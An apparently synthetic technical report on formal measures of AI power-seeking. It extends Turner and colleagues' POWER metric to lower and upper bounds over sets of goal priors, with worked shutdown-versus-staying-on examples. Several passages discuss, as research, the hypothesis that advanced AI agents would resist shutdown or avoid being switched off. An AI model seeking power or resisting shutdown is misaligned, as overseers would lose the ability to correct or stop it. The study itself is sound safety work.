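# Lower and upper power: measuring power-seeking with a set of priors over goals

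## Power as average success over possible goals, and why the prior matters

In AI safety research, power-seeking is the tendency of an agent to move into positions from which it could achieve many different goals. The idea comes from instrumental convergence, Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's hypothesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. If they are right, people can predict some of what an advanced AI system will do without knowing anything about what it wants. For example, they could perhaps predict that it will resist shutdown.

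Proving anything about power-seeking requires a numerical measure of how much power a situation gives an agent. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the standard formal measure, POWER, as roughly how well the agent could do on average over possible goals. The average is weighted by a probability distribution over goals, called a *goal prior*, and the choice of prior can determine which of two situations has higher POWER.

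### States, rewards and optimal value

A Markov decision process models an agent making choices in steps. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state. In a terminal state, every action leads straight back to the same state; shutdown is the usual example.

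Turner and colleagues first describe the environment without a goal, then add the goal as a reward function R, which gives each state s a number R(s). If an agent cares only about being in one room, R is 1 for that room and 0 everywhere else. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, so with γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

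The value of a policy from a starting state s₀ is the expected discounted sum R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₁, s₂, … are the states the agent visits next. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest value any policy can achieve from s. It measures how well an agent with goal R could do from s if it made no mistakes.

### The POWER formula

One prominent view in philosophy takes power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. Averaging V*(s) over a goal prior gives a first attempt at measuring that ability, with two defects. It credits the agent with the reward of the state it already occupies, over which it has no control, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The final definition repairs both:

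POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions drawn from the goal prior. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the starting state and leaves γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, whose weights sum to γ/(1−γ). Multiplying by (1−γ)/γ makes the weights sum to 1, so POWER is a weighted average of the rewards at future steps. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

The agent picks its best policy separately for each reward function, and the averaging comes afterwards. The calculation therefore assumes that the agent knows its own goal, while whoever is measuring its power is uncertain about that goal.

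POWER is at most the highest reward in the environment, averaged over the prior, and it equals that maximum when the agent can reach any state in one step and stay there. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1−γ, so a patient agent gains or loses little POWER by a move it can undo. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) shows that when the prior draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, every state's POWER is at least the mean reward, and equals it where the agent has no choices. Turner also proves that POWER is linear in the prior, so if two priors are mixed with weights θ and 1−θ, each state's POWER is the average of its POWER under the two priors, with the same weights.

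The measure assumes that the agent acts optimally, which sometimes gives odd results. Some policy buys the winning lottery ticket, so the measure counts you as able to win the lottery, though few people would say you have that power. Turner and colleagues raise this example and define a variant for agents that know only some of the good policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) later extended the theory to decision-makers that are not optimal.

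The definition of power-seeking compares two actions available in the same state. Action a seeks more POWER than action a′ when

E[POWER(state after a)] ≥ E[POWER(state after a′)],

where E now averages over the chances in the transition rule, and both sides use the same goal prior and discount rate. The inequality is weak, so when two actions tie, each "seeks more" than the other, and a real difference needs the strict version. Nothing in the definition makes an action power-seeking on its own, without an alternative to compare it with.

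### OFF and ON

The paper's running example is a small environment in which an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or step into a terminal state called OFF. The right-hand room has two places, and from either one the agent can stay put forever or move to the other. One of these places, called ON, serves as a starting point. Suppose that each state's reward is an independent uniform draw from [0,1].

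From OFF, the agent receives reward R(OFF) at every future step. The weighted average of these rewards is R(OFF) for any γ, so the POWER of OFF is the mean of one uniform draw, 1/2.

When the agent starts in ON, let x be the reward of its current place and y the reward of the other place. If x is at least y, the agent stays and collects x at every future step. Otherwise it moves immediately and collects y from the next step on. Either way, its future average is the larger of x and y, again for every γ. The probability that both rewards are below v is v², so the larger reward has density 2v and mean ∫₀¹ v · 2v dv = 2/3.

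An action that leads to ON therefore seeks more POWER than one that leads to OFF. An action that leads to ON with probability 3/4 and to OFF with probability 1/4 scores 3/4 · 2/3 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 5/8. The left-hand room's POWER is also between those of OFF and ON. The agent can stay in one of the room's places but not in the other, so it can occupy the second place only every other step. Starting from the place where it can stay, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is close to 7/12 for a very patient agent (γ near 1). These results match the intuition that more options mean more power.

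### The same two states under other priors

If the prior puts all its probability on a single reward function that assigns 1 to OFF and 0 to every other state, then OFF has POWER 1, the highest possible value, and ON has POWER 0. Under this prior, an agent that shuts itself down for good counts as seeking power, even though it gives up all its other options. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution". To address this, they shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way and check which state has greater POWER under most of the resulting priors.

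For any prior, the POWER of OFF is the mean reward of OFF, and the POWER of ON is the mean of the larger of its two rewards. The table gives these values for five priors. All but those in the first and last rows were calculated for this report.

| Goal prior | OFF | ON |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform rewards | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Independent rewards, each 1 with probability 1/10, otherwise 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
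| Independent rewards, each 1 with probability 9/10, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| A single uniform draw that all states share | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Reward 1 in OFF, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0 |

(With independent rewards of 0 or 1, ON fails only if both of its places pay nothing, which gives 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 and 1 − 0.1² = 0.99.)

Hardly anyone would be certain, as the last prior requires, that an agent wants only to be off, but OFF can have more POWER than ON without that certainty. If that prior has weight θ and the independent uniform prior has weight 1−θ, then by linearity OFF has POWER θ + (1−θ)/2 and ON has POWER (1−θ) · 2/3. Both equal 4/7 at θ = 1/7, and OFF has more POWER for any larger θ (worked out here). So an observer who assigns a probability slightly above 1/7 to the designers having built a system that values only shutdown, and who uses the independent uniform prior otherwise, must call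 switching off the power-seeking move by this measure.

Some readers will accept that result because power is the ability to get what you want, and this agent may well want to be off. Others will say that it misses the point, because the measure was supposed to capture how much the agent could do, not how well its situation suits its probable goals. The formula allows both readings, but the prior plays a different role in each. In the first, it represents beliefs about a particular agent's goals. In the second, it is a standard for measuring the breadth of the agent's abilities, so the choice of prior needs a separate justification.

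### Why a uniform prior is not neutral

The independent uniform prior is the obvious candidate for a standard prior when measuring power. Turner and colleagues call it the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning that no other distribution over rewards between 0 and 1 is more spread out in the information-theoretic sense. It still assumes that every state has the same expected reward, that middling rewards are as common as extreme ones, and that one state's reward gives no information about another's. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions. Moving from OFF to ON nearly doubles the agent's POWER when most states are worthless, adds a tenth when most are excellent, and adds nothing when the states share one reward.

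Philosophers who have tried to define "random goals" disagree about which of these assumptions to make. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues that ignorance justifies only three conditions: the distribution stays the same when utilities are swapped between outcomes, it rules out no region of possible utility functions, and it gives probability zero to agents that value every outcome equally. Tarsney assumes neither uniformity nor independence. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, assumes independence and also requires each outcome's desirability to be distributed symmetrically about a mean that all outcomes share. Tarsney's conditions allow priors arbitrarily close to each of the first four in the table, while Gallow's exclude the two skewed priors and the shared reward.

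In the OFF and ON example, such disagreements change only the size of the gap, but in other cases they change its direction. Tarsney compares agents that are easy to please with agents that are hard to please. The first kind find almost every outcome excellent and mainly want the power to avoid the few bad ones, while the second kind want the power to bring about the few outcomes they like. The two kinds can rank the same pair of situations in opposite orders, even though the prior for each kind treats all outcomes alike.

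The list of states matters as well. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems that supported staying on now support going there. With independent uniform rewards, the best of k draws has mean k/(k+1), so a Dreamland of three states, in each of which the agent can remain, has POWER 3/4, against 2/3 for ON. Thorstad is sympathetic to the reply that a sophisticated agent would value all these states about equally, but notes that it abandons the counting of options that led to the original conclusion. The reply changes the prior by replacing independent rewards with correlated ones. If the Dreamland states share one uniform draw, their POWER falls back to 1/2.

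A uniform prior over all reward functions also leaves out evidence about which goals an agent is likely to have. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that this may be hard. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. They assume, as a simplification, that training selects uniformly from this set. Training data can therefore rule out some goals and still leave open how to weight the rest.

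Information-theoretic empowerment, an older measure, avoids the problem because it needs no prior over goals. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in n steps. But the choice of n is arbitrary, and Turner and colleagues give an environment in which the score depends on whether n is even, no matter how large n is. They also describe two states with equal empowerment, even though only one of them lets the agent choose an early and a late destination independently.

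### From one prior to a set

An observer who cannot justify choosing one prior over the others can keep a set of them, called a credal set in the theory of imprecise probability, and compute POWER under each. Each state then has a lowest and a highest POWER instead of a single value. Suppose the set contains the independent uniform prior, the prior on which only OFF has reward, and all mixtures of the two. Then the POWER of OFF ranges from 1/2 to 1, and the POWER of ON ranges from 0 to 2/3. Because these ranges overlap, the observer needs a decision rule to judge whether moving to ON seeks more power than moving to OFF. The rule could require the same ranking under every prior in the set, compare worst cases, or keep any action that comes first under at least one prior. These rules can give different answers for the same pair of actions, so the question is which one leads to sensible judgments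 about power-seeking.

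## Lower and upper power from a set of priors

### Bounds on an uncertain payoff

The term "credal set" comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended sets of probability distributions from *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) onward. Levi thought a person could reasonably decline to name a single probability when the evidence doesn't support one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds one definite opinion and the whole committee represents one person's beliefs.

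Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed the mathematics in terms of gambles, which assign a payoff to each possible outcome of something uncertain. A gamble's *lower expectation* is its smallest expected payoff under any distribution in the credal set, and its *upper expectation* is the largest. Walley interpreted the lower expectation as roughly the most that a person with those beliefs would pay for the gamble.

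*Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) uses the example of a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7. A gamble that pays 4 for heads and nothing for tails has a lower expectation of 4 × 0.28 = 1.12 and an upper expectation of 4 × 0.7 = 2.8. If the gamble pays 3 for heads and 2 for tails instead, the bounds are 2.28 and 2.7. The range of probabilities is the same in both cases, but the second pair of bounds is closer together because the payoff depends less on how the coin lands.

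### A state as a gamble on the agent's goal

For POWER, the uncertain outcome is the agent's goal. Each state s is a gamble on that goal: if the goal turns out to be the reward function R, the payoff is the best normalized value that the agent can get from s,

g_s(R) = ((1−γ)/γ) · (V*_R(s) − R(s)),

where V*_R is the optimal value when the goal is R. The POWER of s under a goal prior p is the expectation of this gamble, E_p[g_s]. For a credal set M of goal priors, the bounds are

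lower POWER of s = the minimum of E_p[g_s] over all p in M,

upper POWER of s = the maximum of E_p[g_s] over all p in M.

An action is a gamble too. If action a leads to state s′ with probability T(s′), its payoff is g_a(R) = Σ T(s′) · g_s′(R), and its lower and upper POWER are the minimum and maximum of E_p[g_a]. (This construction joins Turner and colleagues' measure to Walley's bounds. The construction, and the results and examples below that name no source, are worked out here.)

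In the running example, the set contains the uniform prior, the shutdown prior (reward only in OFF) and their mixtures. These definitions give the same ranges as before, 1/2 to 1 for OFF and 0 to 2/3 for ON.

The definition needs a common scale for rewards, so all the priors here keep them between 0 and 1. If one prior allowed rewards up to 10, it could set every upper bound merely through its choice of units. Troffaes also assumes that the uncertain outcome does not depend on the decision. For POWER, this means that the agent has the same goal whichever action it takes, which would be false if one of the actions led to retraining. The transition probabilities here are precise, whereas Termine, Antonucci and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Model Checking with Imprecise Markov Reward Models*, study fixed rewards with imprecise transition probabilities.

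If the set contains a single prior, the lower and upper bounds both equal ordinary POWER. At the other extreme, the set could contain every prior on rewards between 0 and 1. It would then include one prior under which every state is certain to have reward 0 and another under which every state is certain to have reward 1. Every state would have lower POWER 0 and upper POWER 1 whatever the environment, so an observer has to exclude some priors to learn anything from the bounds.

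### Mixtures and extreme points

Turner proved that POWER is linear in the prior. This holds because the agent knows its goal when it chooses a policy, so the payoff g_s(R) does not depend on the prior. Linearity would fail for an agent that had to choose its policy before learning its goal. Suppose only the first of ON's two places has reward under one prior, and only the second has reward under another. Under either prior, the uninformed agent knows where to go and earns 1. Under an equal mixture it has to guess, so its expected payoff is 1/2. POWER is 1 in all three cases, because an agent that knows its goal goes to the right place.

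Linearity makes the bounds easy to find. An extreme point of a credal set is a prior that is not a mixture of other priors in the set. If the set has finitely many extreme points p₁, …, p_k, every prior in it is a mixture of them with some weights w₁, …, w_k. The POWER of s under that prior is

w₁E₁ + … + w_kE_k,

where E_i is its POWER under p_i. A weighted average cannot be below the smallest of these numbers or above the largest, so an extreme point attains each bound. For the same reason, adding every mixture of the priors already in a set leaves both bounds where they were. *Separation Properties of Sets of Probability Measures* (2013) states the general fact: a set and its convex hull, which is the set together with all its mixtures, have the same lower and upper expectations.

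The bounds therefore don't depend on whether a credal set includes mixtures of its priors, which is disputed. Levi required mixtures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he saw a credal set as a way to suspend judgment between conflicting distributions, and counted every weighted average of them as a possible resolution of the conflict. But two things can be independent under each of two distributions and dependent under their mixture. Suppose each state independently has reward 1 with probability 1/10 under one prior and 9/10 under another. In an equal mixture, two given states both have reward 1 with probability (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41. Independence would require 0.25, since each has reward 1 with probability 1/2. An observer who is sure that rewards are independent has reason to leave this mixture out. But its POWER in ON is (0.19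 + 0.99)/2 = 0.59, which lies between the values for the original priors, so including it doesn't change the bounds.

POWER is linear in the prior, but it need not be linear in a parameter that describes the prior. Suppose that one of ON's places pays 1 with probability p, the other independently pays 1 with probability 1−p, and p can be anything from 0 to 1. ON fails only if neither place pays, so its POWER is 1 − p(1−p). This equals 1 at p = 0 and p = 1, and falls to 3/4 at p = 1/2. Checking only the two ends of the range would give a POWER of exactly 1 and miss the lower bound of 3/4. The prior at p = 1/2 is not a mixture of the two end priors, because any mixture of those has exactly one paying place. Every value of p gives a different extreme point.

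With infinitely many possible reward functions, the argument needs a further condition. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that in general spaces the convex hull must be compact to guarantee that a set has extreme points. For priors on rewards between 0 and 1, it is enough that the set includes its limits. The payoff g_s is the maximum of finitely many linear functions of the rewards, so it is continuous in them, and some prior in the set attains each bound. If the set leaves out its limits, there may be no such prior. For example, suppose the set contains one prior for each p strictly between 0 and 1, under which each state independently has reward 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The POWER of OFF is then p, which can be arbitrarily close to 0 but never equals it. The lower POWER is still 0 if "minimum" means the greatest lower bound.

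### More options never lower either bound

Each policy available from s visits future states in certain proportions, with early visits counting more than late ones. Call this list of proportions an option. Normalization makes the proportions sum to 1. Turner and colleagues show that optimal value is a maximum over such options, so

g_s(R) = the maximum, over the options d of s, of Σ d(s′) · R(s′).

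If s has every option that t has, and perhaps others, then for s this maximum covers every option it covers for t. Hence g_s(R) ≥ g_t(R) for every reward function R, and E_p[g_s] ≥ E_p[g_t] for every prior p. The prior that gives s its lower POWER gives t no more POWER than s, so the lower POWER of t is no higher than that of s. Likewise, the prior that gives t its upper POWER gives s at least as much. Both bounds are therefore at least as high for s as for t, whatever the credal set.

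For example, we can add a fork from which the agent can step directly into OFF or into either of ON's two places. The fork's payoff is the largest of three rewards, which has mean 3/4 under the independent uniform prior and is 1 under the prior that rewards only OFF. Its POWER therefore ranges from 3/4 to 1. Both ends of this range are at least as high as those for OFF (1/2 to 1) and ON (0 to 2/3). Even an observer who strongly suspects that the agent wants to be off would agree that it has at least as much POWER at the fork as at OFF or ON.

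ON does not have this advantage over OFF, because an agent in ON cannot reach OFF. It has only what Turner and colleagues call a copy of OFF's option, since swapping the names of OFF and one of ON's places turns "stay in OFF" into "stay in that place". A copy is enough to order the bounds if the credal set is symmetric under the swap, so that for every prior p in the set, the prior p′ with the two states' rewards swapped is also in the set. The POWER of ON under p′ is at least the mean reward of that place under p′, which equals the POWER of OFF under p. If p gives OFF its upper POWER, ON has at least as much under p′, so ON's upper bound is at least as high as OFF's. Likewise, if p′ gives ON its lower POWER, OFF has no more than that under p, so OFF's lower bound is no higher than ON's.

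The set containing the uniform prior and the shutdown prior is not symmetric in this way. Adding a prior that rewards only the chosen place in ON makes it symmetric. Both states then have lower POWER 0 and upper POWER 1, so OFF loses its advantage and ON does not gain one.

### Computing the bounds

Suppose that there are finitely many candidate reward functions R₁, …, R_m. The calculation has two stages:

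1. For each R_i, solve the Markov decision process by any standard method. This gives the optimal value of every state, and so the payoffs g_s(R_i).
2. Treat the prior as a list of unknown probabilities p₁, …, p_m that are nonnegative and sum to 1. Minimize Σ p_i · g_s(R_i) subject to whatever limits the credal set places on the probabilities, then maximize it subject to the same limits.

If those limits are linear, such as "goal 1 has probability at most 0.3" or "goal 2 is at least as likely as goal 1", each problem in the second stage is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The first stage does not involve the credal set, so an observer can change the set without repeating that stage. For an action, the observer averages the payoffs over the possible next states before running the linear programs.

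Take three candidate goals for the agent in OFF or ON. The shutdown goal pays 1 in OFF and 0 elsewhere, the place goal pays 1 in one of ON's places and 0 elsewhere, and the indifferent goal pays 0.6 everywhere. The payoffs of OFF under these goals are 1, 0 and 0.6, and those of ON are 0, 1 and 0.6. Suppose that the observer gives the shutdown goal a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 and considers the place goal at least as likely. The resulting credal set has four extreme points:

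| Shutdown goal | Place goal | Indifferent goal | POWER of OFF | POWER of ON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The POWER of OFF therefore ranges from 0.10 to 0.58, and that of ON from 0.54 to 0.90. Here there are so few extreme points that one can list them instead of solving a linear program. This can always be done by hand when there are only two candidate goals, because a credal set over two possibilities has at most two extreme points (*Tractable Inference in Credal Sentential Decision Diagrams*, 2020). With many goals and many limits, the number of extreme points can grow very large, and a linear program finds the best one without listing them all.

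A continuous prior, such as the independent uniform one, covers infinitely many reward functions, so the observer cannot solve the decision process for each. But if the credal set consists of a few such priors and their mixtures, the observer can calculate POWER under each of the original priors, or estimate it from a large sample of reward functions, and take the smallest and largest results.

### Average over chance first, then take the bounds

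Averaging the lower and upper POWER of the states an action may lead to can give badly wrong bounds for the action. Suppose an action leads with equal chance to terminal state A or terminal state B, and the credal set contains one prior that rewards only A, one that rewards only B, and their mixtures. A has POWER 1 under the first prior and 0 under the second, so its interval is [0,1]. B has the same interval, so averaging the two gives [0,1] for the action. But the action's expected POWER is 1/2 under every prior in the set, because any change of prior that lowers A's POWER raises B's by the same amount.

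The action's POWER is 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2 under the first prior and 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · 1 = 1/2 under the second. By linearity, it is also 1/2 under every mixture of the two, so the true interval is the single number 1/2. The lower end of the averaged interval combines the POWER of A under the second prior with the POWER of B under the first, but no prior in the set gives both states zero POWER.

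Averaging the intervals of an action's possible next states gives an interval that contains the action's true one but may be much wider. Under any prior, each next state's POWER is at least its lower POWER, so the action's POWER is at least the average of the lower bounds. The action's lower POWER is therefore at least that average, and by the same reasoning its upper POWER is at most the average of the upper bounds. Suppose an action leads to OFF or ON with equal chance, and the set is again the uniform prior, the shutdown prior and their mixtures. Averaging the states' intervals gives [1/4, 5/6]. The action's POWER is 7/12 under the uniform prior and 1/2 under the shutdown prior, so the correct interval is [1/2, 7/12], a seventh as wide. The two methods give the same lower bound when a single prior gives every possible next state its lower POWER, and the same upper bound when a single prior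 gives every possible next state its upper POWER.

Algorithms for imprecise Markov chains take bounds state by state, so readers who know them may find this surprising. Termine and colleagues work through the time steps and choose the most favorable or unfavorable transition probabilities at each state. This works because the choice at one state does not restrict the choice at another. Škulj (2025) calls this condition "separately specified rows" in *Reversible Imprecise Markov Chains*. Priors over goals don't allow such separate choices, because the agent has the same goal in every state. A prior that makes A worthless can make B valuable, and a calculation that treats A and B separately leaves out that connection.

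The states' intervals don't determine the action's interval. If the set instead contained one prior that rewards both A and B, one that rewards neither, and their mixtures, each state would still have the interval [0,1], but the action would now have it too. Škulj notes that the lower expectations of all possible gambles determine a closed, convex credal set. The POWER bounds of states cover only a few of those gambles, so anyone evaluating actions should keep the set of priors, or the payoffs under each of its extreme points, and not just the intervals.

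### What the width of the interval means

The difference between upper and lower POWER measures how much the POWER of a state or action varies across the priors in the set, not how much the possible results vary. For example, the action that leads to A or B has an interval of width zero, even though an agent that takes it ends up with either everything it wanted or nothing. Similarly, under the uniform prior alone, OFF has a POWER of exactly 1/2, even though its reward could be anything from 0 to 1.

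The interval is also not a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value 95% of the time. Lower and upper POWER have no such percentage, and on Levi's view there is no true value to capture. Levi held that the distributions a person regards as permissible are "neither true nor false", so they are not rival hypotheses about a correct distribution.

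That view does not suit every use of POWER. If a training process produces different goals with fixed frequencies, those frequencies are a correct prior that the observer does not know. If the set includes that prior, the interval must contain the correct POWER. If the priors are instead standards for measuring how broad an agent's abilities are, it is hard to see what would make one of them correct, and Levi's reading fits better. The bounds do not make the middle of the interval more likely than the ends in either case.

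A wide interval can also result from conflicting evidence rather than a lack of evidence. Walley tentatively suggested measuring the weight of evidence by the distance between the bounds, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this goes wrong when evidence conflicts. In its example, one witness reports that a coin favors heads, and an equally reliable witness reports that it favors tails. Similarly, one careful audit of an AI system might conclude that it values only A, and another that it values only B. An observer who kept both conclusions in the set would have plenty of evidence but an interval of [0,1] for each state.

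The same observer would assign a POWER of exactly 1/2 to the action leading to A or B. The interval's width therefore depends on the state or action as well as on the set of priors, and a narrow interval may mean only that the disagreements between priors cancel out. It could also be narrow because the observer left out priors that should have been included, which can't be detected from the interval alone.

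## Which goal priors belong in the set

The observer could not justify a single prior, and the set of all priors gives every state the interval [0,1]. For any set in between, the observer has to say why it includes some priors and excludes others.

Turner and colleagues prove different theorems for different classes of reward distribution: any distribution, distributions with bounded rewards, and distributions that draw every state's reward independently from a common distribution. They use each class to specify how widely a theorem applies, but it can serve equally well as a credal set.

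OFF and ON make a convenient test, since the POWER of OFF is the mean of one reward and the POWER of ON is the mean of the larger of two. The table gives the intervals for the main candidates. (These intervals, and the derivations below that name no source, are worked out here.)

| Priors in the set | OFF | ON |
|---|---|---|
| Every prior on rewards between 0 and 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Independent rewards from one unknown distribution | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
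| The same, with mean reward 1/2 | 1/2 | [1/2, 3/4] |
| The uniform prior mixed with a share ε of any other prior | [(1−ε)/2, (1+ε)/2] | [2(1−ε)/3, (2+ε)/3] |
| Priors that treat all states alike | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| The same, with n states and each goal rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | [1/n, 1−1/n] | [2/n, 1] |
| Every prior on goals that fit the agent's training | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

### Independent rewards from an unknown distribution

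Suppose the observer accepts that rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, but has no idea what the distribution is. This drops the uniform prior's assumption that middling rewards are as common as extreme ones. The improvement is limited, because the set still includes the priors under which every state has reward 0 or every state has reward 1. OFF and ON both have POWER 0 in the first case and POWER 1 in the second. Excluding those two priors hardly matters, because if each state has reward 1 with a probability of one in a million, and 0 otherwise, OFF has a POWER of one in a million and ON has about twice that.

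The trouble comes from the unknown mean. If the observer fixes it at 1/2, OFF has a POWER of exactly 1/2. For ON, let x and y be the rewards of the two places. The larger reward is at least x, so its mean is at least 1/2. It is also at most x + y − xy, because that expression exceeds the larger reward by the smaller reward times (1 − the larger), which is never negative. Independence makes the mean of xy equal to 1/2 · 1/2, so the mean of the larger reward is at most

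1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4.

Both ends of the range occur. If every state has value 1/2, a choice of two states adds nothing, and ON gets 1/2. If a separate fair coin flip sets each state's value to 0 or 1, ON gets 0 only when both of its states have value 0, so it gets 3/4 on average. The proof uses only independence and the two means, so it also covers priors that meet Gallow's conditions (independence and symmetry about a shared mean) if that mean is 1/2.

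One possible reason for setting the mean reward at 1/2 is that the agent seems as likely to be hard to please as easy to please. That is a strong assumption about an agent whose goals are otherwise unknown, and the intervals depend heavily on it. For a general mean m, the same argument puts ON's POWER between m and 1 − (1−m)². If an observer will say only that the mean lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the interval is [0.4, 0.6] for OFF and [0.4, 0.84] for ON. The intervals also depend heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent. If one of ON's two places has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, with each equally likely to be the one with reward 1, both means are still 1/2 but ON has POWER 1.

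### A trusted prior with room for doubt

Robust Bayesian statistics starts from the other end. The statistician picks the best single prior available and then asks how much depends on it. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) describes this approach and gives as a leading example the ε-contamination class, which it credits to Berger and Berliner's work of 1986. Every prior in the class has the form

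(1−ε) · p₀ + ε · q,

where p₀ is the chosen prior and q is any prior from some class of alternatives. One can read ε as the probability that p₀ is badly wrong.

The bounds are easy to calculate if q can be any prior at all. *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) notes that with finitely many possibilities, the class consists of all mixtures of a few special priors, each of which puts the whole share ε on a single possibility. Here the possibilities are reward functions, so

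lower POWER of s = (1−ε) · (POWER of s under p₀) + ε · (the smallest payoff of s for any goal),

and the upper POWER has the largest payoff in place of the smallest. The same formulas hold for the continuous uniform prior, because the worst and best that q can do is still to settle on one goal. A goal that pays 0 everywhere gives every state a payoff of 0, and a goal that pays 1 everywhere gives every state a payoff of 1. With the uniform prior as p₀ and ε = 1/10, OFF gets [0.45, 0.55] and ON gets [0.60, 0.70].

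Those two constant goals give every state and every action, in any environment, an interval of width exactly ε, so the width carries no information about the situation. They also hide differences between sets. Suppose the observer restricts q to priors that treat all states alike, which excludes the shutdown prior. The set is now much smaller, but the intervals for OFF and ON don't change, because the constant goals treat all states alike and are still allowed.

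### Priors that express ignorance

Tarsney's three conditions, by contrast, are meant to reflect only what is justified when you know nothing about an agent's final goals. You have no reason to favor one outcome over another, so the prior should be symmetric. You also have no grounds for excluding any utility function in advance, so every region of utility functions with positive volume should get positive probability, which Tarsney calls regularity. The third condition gives probability 0 to systems that value all outcomes equally, because they effectively have no goals and hardly count as agents. Any mixture of two priors that meet these conditions also meets them, so the class of such priors is convex.

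When the conditions are applied to the rewards of states, they barely restrict the value of POWER. A prior can satisfy every condition while putting 99.9% of its weight on goals whose rewards are all close to 0 and spreading the rest evenly over all goals. OFF and ON then both have POWER close to 0. If the 99.9% goes to goals whose rewards are all close to 1, both have POWER close to 1. Regularity keeps POWER from reaching 0 or 1, so the ends of the interval [0,1] are limits that no prior in the class attains. Symmetry does exclude the shutdown prior and any other prior that gives OFF more POWER than ON, but the intervals do not show this.

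Tarsney's symmetry condition applies to each prior by itself, so it is stricter than requiring only the set as a whole to be symmetric. A symmetric set can still include the shutdown prior, which favors OFF over ON.

The argument from ignorance also no longer applies once the observer knows something about the AI system. People choose what to train a system to do, so an observer who has read the training specification does not have the ignorance that Tarsney describes.

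### Goals that training or a user leaves open

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* made an early proposal for using such knowledge. Its "training-compatible goal set" keeps only goals that fit the agent's behavior in training. The paper illustrates this with CoinRun, a game in which the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin at the end of each level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the agent's behavior in that training. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

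Krakovna and Kramar then asked what such an agent would do in a new situation where it could shut down. Training doesn't determine the rewards of states it never covered, so reshuffling those rewards gives another compatible goal. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals lead it to avoid shutdown. The paper assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that the learned goal is a random draw from the compatible ones, that rewards are nonnegative, that the agent is patient, and that it can't get back to any state from its training.

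A credal set that includes every prior over the compatible goals does not need the random pick, but OFF and ON then both get [0,1], whatever the training was. A reward function that is 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere makes every action optimal, so no record of behavior can rule it out. Excluding constant goals does not help if OFF and ON are both new to the agent, because a goal that rewards only OFF is then as compatible as one that rewards only ON.

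Asking someone is more informative. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, observe that people find it very hard to put exact numbers on how much they value things. They instead keep a range for each reward and ask a user whether the reward is at least b, the midpoint of the range, so each answer halves the range. The questioner can also pose this as a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble.

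Suppose the user answers one such question about each of three rewards, with b = 1/2. The answers are that OFF is worth less than 1/2, one of ON's places is worth at least 1/2, and the other is worth less than 1/2. If the set contains every prior over the rewards that fit these answers, OFF gets [0, 1/2]. ON gets [1/2, 1], because the larger of two rewards is smallest when both are at the bottom of their ranges and largest when both are at the top. These three answers narrow the intervals more than any symmetry assumption would.

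The questions need not pin down every reward. In tests on 20 randomly generated decision processes with 50 rewards each, Regan and Boutilier chose questions by how much they mattered to the policy's worst-case regret. On average, they found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions, when the reward ranges still had 67.8% of their original total length. Always asking about the widest range cut the total length to 15.6% of the original but found good policies more slowly.

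All this concerns what the user wants. The answers bound an AI agent's POWER only if the agent has adopted the user's goals, which is often in doubt in a safety assessment.

### How much each goal counts

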